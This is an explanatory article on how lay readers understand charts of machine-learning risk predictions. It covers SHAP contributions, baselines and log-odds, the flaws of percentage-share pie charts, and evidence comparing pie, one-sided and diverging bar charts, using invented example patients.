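# How lay readers understand charts that explain machine-learning risk predictions

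## What a risk prediction and its explanation contain

A risk prediction model is a computer program that takes facts about a person and returns the probability that something will happen to them, such as developing diabetes or defaulting on a loan. Many of these models are now built with machine learning, which derives the program's rules from records of past cases. The rules are often too complex for anyone to follow, so developers attach an explanation to the prediction, usually a chart of how much each fact raised or lowered the probability. Patients, loan applicants and app users increasingly see these charts, and most of them are lay readers, with no training in machine learning or statistics. Research has concentrated on how clinicians use such explanations, as Ngai, Bradbury and Homm point out in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), and much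 less is known about how other people use them.

### The risk score and the features behind it

The risk score is the probability that the model returns. It is usually hard to interpret without a time period, since a 10% risk of stroke over five years is far more alarming than 10% over a lifetime. For example, one model from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, estimates the risk of intermittent claudication (leg pain on walking, from narrowed arteries) within four years. Another estimates the risk of stroke within five years for people with an irregular heartbeat.

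Each fact that goes into a model is a feature. The claudication model has seven: age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, cigarettes smoked per day, diabetes and coronary heart disease. Its simplified form is a table of points, which *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models* (Van Belle and Van Calster, 2015) uses to draw two different pictures. The first shows the whole model, which is the same for everybody. Diabetes and heart disease are worth 5 points each, being male is worth 3, and age is worth from 0 to 7.

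The other picture describes one patient, a 55-year-old man with diabetes and slightly raised blood pressure who smokes six cigarettes a day. He scores 14 points in the table, which corresponds to a four-year risk of 2%. Diabetes adds 5 of those points. Heart disease adds none because he does not have it, although it has as much weight as diabetes in the model as a whole.

Specialists call a picture of the whole model a global explanation and a picture of one prediction a local one. The two can look alike. SHAP, the most widely used explanation software, draws both with the same command, according to the documentation of SHAP's *bar plot*. The command shows the average size of each feature's effect, ignoring its sign, if it is given data on many people, and one person's own figures if it is given data on that person alone. Someone who received the global chart by mistake could easily think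 it described them. Lay readers usually want to know about their own result, so local charts concern them most.

### Baseline, contributions and the additivity rule

A local explanation starts from a baseline, which is usually the model's average prediction. The baseline can also be the prediction for a reference person. In its explanations for the cancer risk tool QCancer, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) uses a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker with a body mass index (BMI) of 25 and no symptoms.

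A contribution, or feature attribution in technical terms, is the signed amount by which one feature moves the prediction away from the baseline. A plus sign means the feature raises the predicted risk, and a minus sign means it lowers it.

Person A, an invented example, has a predicted diabetes risk of 24%. The baseline is 10%. A's family history adds 12 percentage points, BMI adds 6 and blood pressure adds 4, while age takes off 5 and exercise takes off 3. The pattern is a plausible one: the diabetes app that Willson, Radityo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results*, developed in Indonesia shows a user whose family history is the main driver and whose age lowers the risk. A's figures follow the additivity rule:

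prediction = baseline + sum of contributions

24 = 10 + 12 + 6 + 4 − 5 − 3

The rule is also a quick way to check any display that prints all the numbers. If they do not add up, something is missing or the units are wrong.

According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the software by default explains some common types of model in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On that scale, A's baseline of 10% would appear as about −2.20 and the prediction of 24% as about −1.15. The contributions still add up in log-odds, but lay readers can't use them until someone translates them.

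The sign of a contribution depends on the baseline. A's exercise takes off 3 points because it compares well with the average. If the baseline were instead a person younger and fitter than A, both age and exercise could raise the risk, and the prediction would still be 24%. In their charts, Van Belle and Van Calster set zero at the lowest contribution each feature can make, so no bar is negative. They note that setting zero at the average would make some contributions negative without changing the model.

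### How SHAP divides the difference

For A, the explanation has to divide 14 points among five features. This is difficult because the effect of one feature depends on which others the model already has. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the points using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

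Suppose a smaller model used only A's family history and BMI. With neither, it predicts 10%. With family history alone it predicts 18%, with BMI alone 12%, and with both 28%. If family history goes in first, it adds 8 points and BMI then adds 10. If BMI goes in first, it adds 2 points and family history then adds 16. Neither order is more correct than the other, so SHAP averages them, which gives 12 points for family history and 6 for BMI. The full model has five features, so SHAP averages what each feature adds over all 120 possible orders.

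A simpler method is to set each feature back to its baseline value, one at a time, and see how far the prediction falls. Rago and colleagues also did this, for a fictitious patient named Joyce Acorn, who is 65, smokes heavily, has indigestion and a poor appetite, and finds it hard to swallow. QCancer puts her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.90%. Changed one at a time, difficulty swallowing accounts for 30.8 points of that, age for 28.7, indigestion for 22.1, smoking for 17.7 and loss of appetite for 11.3, while her BMI lowers it by 2.2. These add up to 108 points, for a risk of 32%. Each figure is correct individually, since her predicted risk would drop to about 1% without the swallowing problem, for example. But her symptoms compound one another, and the method counts the shared part several times.

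SHAP's figures do add up, but none of them shows how the predicted risk would change if, for example, the patient could swallow normally. Rago and colleagues told their participants that a SHAP percentage represents "an indicative importance only".

The averaging also leaves a decision to the developer. Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so the software has to fill it in, either by averaging over other people's values or by using the value of a reference person. Lundberg and Lee proved that their way of sharing out the difference is the only one that meets three reasonable conditions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, points out that the proof assumes this decision has already been made, and that the decision affects the numbers. For example, neither Joyce nor the baseline patient has heartburn, so heartburn contributes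 exactly zero. If the baseline were instead an average over real patients, some of whom have heartburn, its absence would probably lower her predicted risk a little.

### Person A in five charts

In a pie chart, A's five features become five slices. A slice cannot be negative, so the designer drops the signs and sets each slice's angle by that contribution's percentage of the total size of all five. Family history fills two-fifths of the circle, followed by BMI, age, blood pressure and exercise. Only colour then separates age and exercise, which lower the risk, from the other three. The slices cannot show the 10% or the 24%, so these have to be printed beside the circle.

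A one-sided bar chart has the same content in a different shape. All five bars extend right from the left edge, with the longest at the top. Age comes third, between BMI and blood pressure, and only its colour shows that it shifts the risk in the opposite direction from those two. Willson and colleagues use red for features that raise the risk and green for those that lower it.

A diverging bar chart has a vertical line down the middle. The bars for family history, BMI and blood pressure extend to its right, and those for age and exercise extend to its left. A bar's position shows the direction of the factor's effect, and colour only repeats this information.

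A waterfall plot also shows the baseline and the prediction. Each bar starts where the last one ended, so the chart is a running total. SHAP's version reads from the bottom up, with the smallest contribution first. For A, it begins at 10%, falls to 7% with exercise, rises to 11% with blood pressure, falls to 6% with age, rises to 12% with BMI and ends at 24% with family history. The bars are ordered only by size. A's risk was never 6%, and the model did not process exercise before family history.

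A force plot shows all this in one horizontal strip. *AcME* (2021), a paper on a faster explanation method, explains that a waterfall plot gives every contribution its own row, while a force plot puts them all in the same row, with the positive ones on the left and the negative ones on the right. The two groups meet at the prediction, with the largest contributions closest to it. For A, family history covers the stretch from 12% to 24%, BMI from 6% to 12% and blood pressure from 2% to 6%. To the right of 24%, age covers 24% to 29% and exercise 29% to 32%. The baseline, which SHAP defines as the value the contributions start from, is at 10%, within the BMI segment. The risk-raising features are on the left, whereas a diverging bar chart normally has them on the right.

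### What a reader should be able to say afterwards

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, define comprehension as an understanding of the model's output for one person, together with the size and direction of each feature's effect. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, also ask whether readers grasp that the effects add up. Someone who has understood A's chart, along with any numbers printed beside it, should be able to say:

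- A's risk is 24%, and the explanation starts from 10%.
- Family history mattered most, and BMI came next.
- Family history, BMI and blood pressure raised the risk. Age and exercise lowered it.
- Family history added 12 points, twice as much as BMI. BMI and blood pressure together added 10.
- The chart does not show what causes diabetes, or what A's risk would be if A changed something.

The last item is the hardest to get across. The patterns a model finds in records are not necessarily causal, as Van Belle and Van Calster acknowledge of their own models. Joyce's BMI of 30.6 lowers her predicted cancer risk, but this is not a reason to gain weight. Even within the model, a feature's contribution doesn't show how much the prediction would change if that feature changed. In the two-feature example, BMI contributes 6 points, but removing BMI while keeping family history lowers the prediction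 from 28% to 18%, a drop of 10 points.

### Three ways to measure whether a chart works

Preference is which display readers choose or say they like best. Willson and colleagues measured it by having 114 people compare a pie chart, a one-sided bar chart and a diverging bar chart. Self-rated clarity is how clear or understandable readers say a display is. Kaufman and colleagues had participants read explanations of loan decisions and asked them, "How easy was it for you to understand the model output?" Tested comprehension is the share of factual questions about a display that readers answer correctly. Kaufman and colleagues also asked their participants whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. Collaris and colleagues asked nine such questions about each chart, including what combined effect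 two features had on the price of a house.

The labels in published studies do not always match these definitions. Willson and colleagues report a "user comprehension" score, but it measures self-rated clarity, since it consists of 12 people's ratings on a five-point scale. Ngai and colleagues interviewed 15 participants, collected ratings from 14 of them, and then scored the interviews for actual understanding. This is closer to a test, though the researchers judged what participants said instead of checking it against a key of right answers.

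## Turning contributions into percentages

A pie chart shows positive amounts that make up a whole. Two of A's contributions are negative, and the five together do not make up a whole that a reader would recognise. *The humble pie chart* (2017), a blog post from the UK's Office for National Statistics, says that the data must add up to 100% and that designers with negative or zero values should choose another chart. *Pie and doughnut charts*, guidance from the NHS Business Services Authority, says that a mix of positive and negative numbers in one pie "does not make any sense".

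### The formula and what it discards

Willson and colleagues offer a pie chart in their Indonesian diabetes app all the same, because people in their surveys rated it highly. To draw it, they convert each feature's SHAP value into a percentage share:

Pᵢ = |Sᵢ| / (|S₁| + |S₂| + … + |Sₙ|) × 100%

Sᵢ is the contribution of feature i, Pᵢ is its share, and the vertical bars remove the sign. The sizes of A's contributions are 12, 6, 4, 5 and 3 points, which add up to 30. Family history therefore takes 12/30 of the circle, or 40%. BMI takes 20%, blood pressure 13.3%, age 16.7% and exercise 10%.

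These percentages are all positive and add up to 100%, so they technically follow the guidance. But they are percentages of 30 points, the combined size of all the upward and downward contributions. A's risk is 24%, which is 14 points above the baseline, so the 30 appears nowhere else in A's result.

Persons B and C, invented like A, have the same baseline of 10%. Their contributions, in points of risk, are very different from A's:

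| Feature | A | B | C | Share for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | +12 | +1.2 | −2.4 | 40% |
| BMI | +6 | +0.6 | −1.2 | 20% |
| Blood pressure | +4 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 13.3% |
| Age | −5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 16.7% |
| Exercise | −3 | −0.3 | +0.6 | 10% |
| Predicted risk | 24% | 11.4% | 7.2% | |

The pies for A, B and C have slices of the same sizes. A's and B's pies are identical, including the colours, although A's risk is more than twice the average and B's is barely above it. C's risk is below average, and everything that raises A's risk lowers C's, but their pies differ only in that red and green are swapped. On a black-and-white printout, those two pies look identical.

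This happens because multiplying all the contributions by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. B's contributions are A's multiplied by 0.1, and C's are A's multiplied by −0.2. With a baseline of 10%, multiplying A's contributions by the right number can give almost any risk from 0% to 100%, so A's pie fits nearly every possible prediction. The one exception is a person whose contributions are all zero, who has no pie because the formula divides by zero. Someone whose contributions are a thousandth the size of A's still has a full pie, and family history still fills two-fifths of it.

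The app also displays the risk itself, so a user can see whether it is 24% or 11.4%, but the chart meant to explain that number is the same in both cases. Printing the total of 30 points beside the circle would fix this, because a reader could then work out that family history accounts for 40% of 30, or 12 points, though it would be simpler to print the 12 directly.

The shares also depend on one another. Suppose A takes up running, so that exercise takes off 8 points instead of 3, and no other contribution changes. A's risk falls to 19%, but the total rises to 35 points, so BMI's share falls from 20% to 17% even though BMI still adds 6 points. An app where people log their habits daily could therefore show a shrinking BMI slice to someone whose weight has not changed.

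### Three readings of "BMI 17%"

In Willson and colleagues' example, a card about BMI has 17.0% in its title. This is BMI's share of the "total risk influence" for a user with a BMI of 24.7. The app's main result, the user's risk of diabetes, is also a percentage, so a reader has to realise that the two percentages measure different things.

After taking up running, A has the same 17% for BMI, a risk of 19% and a total influence of 35 points. The 17% is BMI's share of the total influence, or about 6 points. A reader could mistake it for 17 points of risk, which would nearly triple BMI's effect and make it explain nearly all of the 19%. A reader could also mistake it for 17% of the risk, or about 3 points, which would halve BMI's effect.

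The last reading is an easy mistake to make, since a pie chart normally divides up a total and the only total on the screen is the risk. Rago and colleagues included it among the wrong answers when they asked people what a feature's percentage meant, and members of the public picked the right definition of a SHAP percentage about as often as they would by guessing. But a pie chart can't divide up the risk. A's original risk of 24% is a baseline of 10 points, plus 22 from the features that raise it, minus 8 from those that lower it, so the positive parts alone add up to 32 points, more than the total.

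### Why overlapping effects cannot be slices

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by measuring each feature's effect directly. The reset method that Rago and colleagues applied to Joyce Acorn, their fictitious cancer patient, does this. Its technical name is Occlusion-1, and its definition is short:

effect of a feature = prediction for the person − prediction with that one feature at its reference value

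The name "occlusion" comes from work on images, where researchers cover part of a picture and measure how far the model's output falls. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, describes Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, as the same kind of test, except that many combinations of features are covered instead of one feature at a time.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that Occlusion-1 is good at showing what each feature does on its own. But in general, these effects add up to the total change, a property called completeness, only when the model simply adds its features together.

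The two-feature model of family history and BMI shows why. Resetting family history lowers its prediction by 16 points and resetting BMI lowers it by 10. These add up to 26, but the two features together raise the risk by only 18 points, from 10% to 28%. Family history alone adds 8 points, BMI alone adds 2, and the other 8 appear only when both are present. Resetting either feature removes those 8 points, so Occlusion-1 counts them twice. SHAP gives half of them to each feature, so its contributions are 12 and 6.

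This is why Joyce's six effects added up to about 108 points, although the risk was 31.9%. As fractions of that risk, difficulty swallowing would account for 97%, age for 90%, indigestion for 69%, smoking for 55% and loss of appetite for 35%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they cannot all be slices of one pie chart.

The app's formula would force the contributions to fit the pie, but this would cause a worse error than a wrong total. Difficulty swallowing would shrink to 27% of the pie, and readers who took this slice as a share of Joyce's risk would conclude that she would still have a risk of about 23% without the symptom. The model actually predicts 1.1% in that case.

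Epidemiologists met this problem long before designers of explanations did. They measure the share of deaths from a disease that would not have happened if nobody had been exposed to a given risk factor. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, add up the published shares for oesophageal cancer worldwide: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high BMI and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. The total is 115.8%, even before counting any other cause. They solve this by giving the combined effects their own shares. The five factors separately then account for 41.9% (including 16.3% for smoking by itself), their combinations for about 33% and everything else for 25.4%. These shares add up to 100%, but five factors have 26 possible combinations, which is too many slices for a patient to read. The method also rests on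 assumptions that Lee and Wu call difficult to check.

In *Pie and doughnut charts*, the Office for National Statistics rules out these charts for data that can exceed 100%, such as survey questions where people may tick several answers. The same rule covers Joyce's risk, because a single point of it can depend on her age, her smoking and her swallowing at once.

Overlap can also make the effects too small. If a model uses both weight and BMI, resetting only one of them may hardly change the prediction, because the other still carries most of the same information. Some of the lay readers Ngai and colleagues interviewed about a diabetes display thought that age, weight and BMI were too closely related to isolate the effect of one, and this seemed to lower their trust in the explanation.

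With SHAP values, a designer can merge such features into a single "body weight" entry, but has to add their contributions before removing the signs. If weight contributes +8 points and BMI −2, their joint contribution is +6. Removing the signs first would make it 10, which would inflate the total influence and shrink every other slice.

### Contributions in log-odds

The arithmetic so far assumes that contributions are in points of risk, but often they are not. Willson and colleagues built their diabetes model with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. By default, SHAP gives the contributions for an XGBoost model that predicts yes or no in log-odds, a scale on which A's baseline of 10% is about −2.20. Only the total of these contributions and the baseline can be converted back into a probability. *Integrating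 the Hospital Frailty Risk Score into Explainable Machine Learning*, a Chilean study of deaths from pneumonia, adds the baseline and all the contributions in log-odds, converts the sum to a probability and divides that by the baseline probability. For A, dividing 24% by 10% would give 2.4 times the average risk.

A contribution can't be converted into a fixed number of percentage points, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A contribution of +0.5 raises a risk of 1% to 1.6%, a risk of 10% to 15.5% and a risk of 50% to 62%. Printing it as "+50%" or any other fixed number would therefore be wrong. *Improving sport horse selection using machine learning* explains, for a model that predicts which horses will become champions, that a positive value always raises the probability but its size is a change in log-odds.

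Willson and colleagues do not state which scale they used, only that they converted "raw SHAP values from the XGBoost model". "Raw" is SHAP's name for the default setting, which would mean log-odds, but it could equally mean values not yet converted to percentages.

A related paper, *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025), does not settle the matter. It describes software that uses ChatGPT to put SHAP charts into words, and Latifa Dwiyanti is also one of the app's authors. Its example is an XGBoost model of liver disease, again with no scale named. One patient's prediction is 0.76, and the largest contribution, from a liver enzyme, is +0.30. If 0.76 were log-odds, the patient's risk would be 68%. But the listed contributions add up to 0.62, which implies a baseline of about 0.14. That is plausible as a probability, since 9.6% of the people in the data had liver disease, but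 as log-odds it would mean an average risk above 50%. So the values are likely to be probabilities, with the enzyme adding 30 percentage points, but a patient should not have to work this out.

Percentage shares depend on the scale used to calculate them, but they can hide which scale that was, because units cancel when one contribution is divided by the total. In the two-feature model, family history has 67% of the influence when SHAP values are calculated in probability and 69% when they are calculated in log-odds. That difference is too small to notice in a pie chart, but larger ones occur. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compared the two scales for one model across many people, and even the order of the most important features changed.

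Log-odds are arguably the better scale when a risk is close to 0% or 100%. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of two cues that support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%. Both cues therefore look unimportant on the probability scale, and a developer checking the model needs to know that they matter. The probability is still more useful to a patient who wants to know how much a fact changes their risk.

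SHAP can calculate contributions directly in probability if the developer supplies a set of background cases and uses the method that relies on them. *Radiomics-based explainable artificial intelligence to predict treatment response*, a study of lung radiotherapy, used the probability setting because log-odds are "difficult to interpret", which is an even stronger reason to use it in an app for the public.

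### Points, shares, ranks or words

Points of risk keep the most information. "BMI added 6 points" gives a direction and a size, and a reader can add it to the other contributions to get 24%. Some evidence suggests that people without training find the idea natural. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports an experiment in which 34 online workers saw a small model of disease risk where a cough and a fever together raised someone's risk from 20 to 80. The workers divided the 60 points between the two symptoms as they thought best. Overall, they found an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer, the most intuitive. But dividing points between two symptoms is easier than reading a chart of ten features.

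Readers can easily confuse "6 points" with "6%". BMI's 6 points are 60% of A's baseline risk, but a reader who takes them as a 6% increase would expect the risk to rise from 10% to 10.6%. Points also work poorly for very small contributions. B's would round to 1, 1, 0, −1 and 0, or need decimals that suggest more precision than the model has.

Willson and colleagues introduced percentage shares to make SHAP values more intuitive, but they did not test them against points. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts in industrial process control similarly found raw SHAP values unhelpful and preferred percentages such as "73% of max speed". These experts were not lay readers, but they had no background in SHAP either. Unlike "17% of total risk influence", "73% of max speed" has an obvious whole, the machine's top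 speed.

A designer who uses shares also has to explain what they are shares of. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides an explanation should state what readers can and cannot conclude from it, instead of expecting them to know. For A's pie, a suitable note might be: "The slices compare the strength of five effects, some of which lower your risk. They are not parts of your 24%."

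Ranks are easier to read. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants often read the order of the features and the direction of each effect correctly, although four of them also inferred which way a feature should change. A ranking cannot show that family history had twice the effect of BMI in A's case, or that BMI and age were nearly tied. A and B have the same ranking, just as they have the same pie chart. Separate lists for features that raise the risk and features that lower it would at least distinguish A from C. Ranks are also the safest choice for a developer who has only log-odds values, though the order may differ on the probability scale.

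Words can describe a contribution better than shares can if the designer ties them to points. Suppose "slightly" means less than 2 points and "strongly" means 10 or more. A's family history then raises the risk strongly and B's raises it slightly, a difference the pie chart cannot show. If the words are based on shares instead, B gets the same alarming sentence as A, because family history has a 40% share for both people.

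## Choosing between a pie chart, a one-sided bar chart and a diverging bar chart

The Indonesian diabetes app lets each user choose between a pie chart and a one-sided bar chart of the same percentage shares. Willson and colleagues chose these two charts based on public surveys, then tried out the app, with both charts, on a small group of people. Very few other studies have tested these charts with lay readers of a risk prediction, so it makes sense to look closely at what the surveys and the trial measured.

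### The diabetes app's surveys

The first survey asked 333 people about health information in general. One of their three main complaints was that complex data is hard to understand. In the second survey, 183 people compared seven charts. Four came from explanation software: SHAP's bar, waterfall and force plots, and a bar plot from LIME, another method that fits a simple model around one prediction. The team drew a pie chart, a bar chart and a radar chart themselves. The pie chart scored 8.69 out of 10 and the team's bar chart scored 8.54.

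Willson and colleagues call these comprehension scores, but they are almost certainly self-ratings. The paper describes no questions with right answers, treats the result as a "clear user preference", and calls all the surveys "user preference surveys" in its abstract. The pie chart's 8.69 therefore reflects how well people felt they understood it. The paper gives no scores for the other five charts and no measure of spread for any chart, so the 0.15 gap between the pie and bar charts is best treated as a tie.

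The result is also weaker evidence about layout than it seems. LIME's standard plot is a diverging bar chart, with bars on both sides of a zero line. It scored well below the simplified charts, but a diverging bar chart that the team drew for the third survey came second. The raw feature names and unexplained numbers that such software prints by default may have put people off more than the direction of the bars did.

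That third survey asked 114 people to choose between a pie chart, a one-sided bar chart and a diverging bar chart. The one-sided bar chart got the most votes, with 45 (39.5%). Willson and colleagues report that the diverging bar chart came second, but they don't give percentages for it or the pie chart. If everyone voted once, the diverging bar chart got between 35 and 44 votes and the pie chart between 25 and 34.

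With 114 voters, the 95% interval around the one-sided bar chart's 39.5% share runs from about 30% to 49%. That includes 33%, the share each chart would get if the public were evenly split. Even if the diverging bar chart got only 35 votes, a lead of 45 to 35 would occur by chance about three times in ten. The lead over the pie chart is harder to judge. A lead of 45 to 25 would probably be real, but 45 to 34 could easily be chance, and the paper's remark that preferences were "closely divided" suggests the smaller lead.

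Twelve people aged 20 to 64 used the prototype and rated eight statements on a five-point scale. The pie chart and the bar chart both averaged 3.75 for clarity, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 1.09. The 95% interval is about 0.7 either way, so the true average for either chart could be anywhere from 3.1 to 4.4. The identical averages therefore do not show that the charts are equally clear. Which chart people preferred seemed to vary with their occupation and education.

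Both charts also scored below the team's target of 4.0. The app scored 4.31 overall because people gave higher ratings to the other six statements, several of which were about the accompanying text.

### What patients prefer

Larger preference studies exist for a related kind of chart, which shows patients their prognosis. Dowen, Sidhu and colleagues surveyed 177 kidney patients at clinics in New Zealand for *Communicating projected survival with treatments for chronic kidney disease* (2017). Each patient saw four charts of survival after a transplant: a pie chart, a histogram (here, ordinary bars), a survival curve and a pictograph (a grid of small symbols representing people). For each chart, patients had to choose the correct reading from a list, for example that people who have a transplant before needing dialysis live longer.

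Patients gave 81% correct answers with the pictograph, 79% with the histogram, 77% with the pie chart and 69% with the survival curve. The differences between the first three are too small to mean much with 177 people. But the pie chart was the clear favourite, with 36% of the stated preferences. Although patients read the pictograph best, 15% of the stated preferences came with a comment that it was the least easy to read.

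*Head and neck cancer patients' preferences for individualized prognostic information* describes focus groups in which patients also liked the pie chart, finding it clear at a glance and less confronting than a diagram of 100 people. The strongest result for pies comes from a study by Tolbert, summarised in the systematic review *Visualization formats of patient-reported outcome measures in clinical practice*. Tolbert showed 629 cancer patients what proportion of people had improved, stayed the same or got worse on two treatments. The patients preferred pies for this, and they read pies and pictographs more accurately than bar charts.

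Other groups preferred different formats. Ngai and colleagues summarise a study in which leukaemia patients preferred vertical bars to both horizontal bars and pies, and Dowen and colleagues cite one in which surgical patients liked survival curves best. *Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information* reports two online trials that did not include a pie. In these trials, 35.6% of people ranked a bar chart first and 33.3% ranked plain text first, while comprehension hardly differed between formats. People also tended to prefer the format they had just used, and 49.6% of those who had received the bar chart ranked it first. An earlier review, *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, describes an experiment with eight formats, two of them pies, in which people preferred a bar chart but their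 preference was not significantly linked to their comprehension.

Designers can learn little from this about which chart to use, except that people like charts they already know. The lay readers Ngai and colleagues interviewed also relied heavily on familiar chart types, and the researchers recommend common ones such as bar and pie charts.

The pie chart's good results with patients apply only partly here, because a prognosis divides a real whole, such as 100 patients, into those who will be alive in five years and those who will not. Tolbert's three groups also add up to a whole. A's contributions do not, so these studies show that lay readers can read a pie chart of people, but not that they can read one of positive and negative influences.

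### Why experts recommend bars

William Playfair, who had already introduced the bar chart, published the first pie chart in 1801, showing how the land of the Turkish Empire was divided between Asia, Europe and Africa. Spence (2005) writes in *No Humble Pie*, with some sympathy for the public, that most experts advise against pie charts and the public ignores this advice.

Much of the case against pie charts rests on an experiment that Cleveland and McGill reported in *Graphical Perception* (1984). They made up ten sets of five numbers, each set adding up to 100, and drew every set as both a pie chart and a bar chart. They told 54 people which part was the largest and asked them to judge by eye what percentage of it each of the others was. Three people misunderstood the instructions, which left 51.

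On average, errors with the pie chart were 1.96 times as large as errors with the bar chart. Cleveland and McGill measured error on a logarithmic scale. Converted back to percentage points, a typical error was about 4 points for a pie chart and 2 for a bar chart. The pie chart was more accurate in only 3 of the 40 comparisons. Errors of about 16 points or more occurred in roughly one in 11 pie judgments and one in 80 bar judgments. The researchers found no difference in accuracy between participants who were housewives without technical experience and those who worked in technical jobs.

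Cleveland and McGill's explanation is that all the bars start from the same line, so a reader only has to compare where they end, which people do well. A pie has no common starting line, and they assumed that readers judge its angles. That is doubtful, because Skau and Kosara (2016), in *Arcs, Angles, or Areas*, tested versions of the pie that isolated its angles, arcs or areas, and found angle to be the least important cue. The errors that Cleveland and McGill measured are valid whichever cue readers used.

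Their question also favoured bars, because it asked people to compare one part with another. Simkin and Hastie varied the question in *An Information-Processing Analysis of Graph Perception* (1987). People compared parts most accurately with simple bars, less accurately with a single bar divided into segments, and least accurately with pies. But they estimated a part's share of the whole as accurately with pies as with simple bars, and less accurately with the divided bar.

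In a series of experiments, Spence and Lewandowsky (*Displaying proportions and percentages*, 1991) found little difference between pie and bar charts, and both did better than a table. Pie charts had a slight advantage for complicated judgments, such as whether two parts together are bigger than two others. *The cost of pie charts* (2019) argues that it is hard to find a task that does not favour one of the charts, and that an ordinary bar chart isn't a fair comparison because it does not show the whole.

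Perceptual Edge's *A Pie in the Face for Information Visualization Research* argues that one reported advantage of pies might have disappeared if the bars had had a scale, because readers could then have looked up the value where each bar ended. Bar charts in phone apps often have no axis, so readers lose some of the accuracy that bars can offer.

The ranking of position above length and angle has held up reasonably well. According to Koop's (2022) lecture slides, Heer and Bostock repeated the test in 2010 with online workers, using the same three kinds of judgment, and position was again the most accurate. But Davis, Pu and colleagues, who also repeated the experiment, point out that people differ in how well they read each type of chart, so the chart that is best on average may not be the best for a particular user.

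The errors matter less when the values appear beside the chart, and the diabetes app prints every percentage in a legend. Few (2007), a long-standing critic of pie charts, argues that a pie with printed values is just an awkwardly arranged table. Cleveland and McGill agree that a table would be better if only exact numbers mattered, but they hold that people use charts to see patterns. A risk explanation needs to show a fairly specific pattern.

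### Matching the chart to the reader's task

Person A's contributions are +12 points for family history, +6 for BMI, +4 for blood pressure, −5 for age and −3 for exercise. The table below applies the perception results to the judgments a reader has to make about these contributions. Its entries are inferences, since none of the experiments used signed contributions.

| What the reader has to judge | Pie | One-sided bar | Diverging bar |
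|---|---|---|---|
| Is family history bigger than BMI? | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Is BMI (+6) bigger than age (−5)? | Hard | Easy | Harder, because the bars point in opposite directions |
| Did age raise or lower the risk? | Colour only | Colour only | Side of the line, and colour |
| Do the raising features outweigh the lowering ones? | Easy if the slices are grouped by colour | The reader has to add up bars | The reader has to add up bars |

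Most of these are comparisons between parts, for which bars work better. A pie chart works about as well when people estimate a share of the whole, but the whole here is A's total influence of 30 points, which readers don't need to know.

The difference matters when contributions are close. As percentages of the largest contribution, the measure Cleveland and McGill used, A's BMI is 50%, age is 42% and blood pressure is 33%. These gaps are only 8 or 9 points, so a typical pie error of 4 points in each of two neighbouring slices is enough to make them look equal, and one of the larger errors could easily reverse them. With an error of 2 points per bar, readers will usually still see the right order.

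The pie's one advantage is that it can show whether a person's risk is above the baseline, if the designer groups the red slices together and the green slices together. A's circle is then 73% red and 27% green. Whenever more than half the circle is red, the risk is above the baseline, because the features that raise it outweigh those that lower it. Pies are good for this judgment because it involves estimating a share of the whole and combining several parts. However, the designer can't also order the slices by size, because that would put A's green age slice between two red ones. The pie still can't show whether the risk is far above the baseline or barely above it.

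A one-sided bar chart is best for comparing sizes. All five bars start at the same line and run in the same direction, so readers can easily see that BMI had slightly more effect than age. It also uses a narrow screen well. If the plotting area is 300 pixels wide, each point of A's risk takes up 25 pixels, compared with about 18 in a diverging chart that runs from −5 to +12, or 12.5 if the diverging chart's two sides are equally wide.

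The weakness is direction, because a reader who doesn't take in the colours will conclude that age is the third-biggest reason for A's risk.

One of the 12 people who tried the diabetes app had a background in visual communication design. They said that putting risk-raising and risk-lowering factors together in one graphic made it less clear, and they recommended a diverging bar chart. This participant also suggested separating factors that users can control, such as exercise, from those they can't, such as family history. Willson and colleagues name both ideas as possible improvements to the app.

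This is one participant's opinion, but the argument is good. The direction of a contribution matters as much as its size, and position is the visual cue people read most accurately. A diverging chart shows direction by position, so a reader who ignores the legend or can't tell red from green still sees two groups of bars. A short heading over each side, such as "lowers your risk" and "raises your risk", makes clear what each group means.

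In a diverging bar chart, bars on opposite sides of the central line are harder to compare. BMI's bar extends 6 points to the right and age's bar 5 points to the left, so a reader has to compare their lengths and can't just see which one ends further along. In a second experiment, Cleveland and McGill found that errors in judging length were between 1.4 and 2.5 times those in judging position. They used segments of stacked bars, which often don't share a starting line. The difference is probably smaller for a diverging chart, because all its bars start from the centre.

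The order of the bars also matters. *An experiment in graphical perception*, a follow-up to the 1984 study, found that accuracy depends on the distance between the things people are comparing, and *Four Experiments on the Perception of Bar Charts* reports that people compare adjacent bars more accurately than widely separated ones. If A's diverging chart runs from the most positive bar to the most negative, age is at the bottom, three rows below BMI. Ordering the bars by size, regardless of sign, puts age and BMI next to each other.

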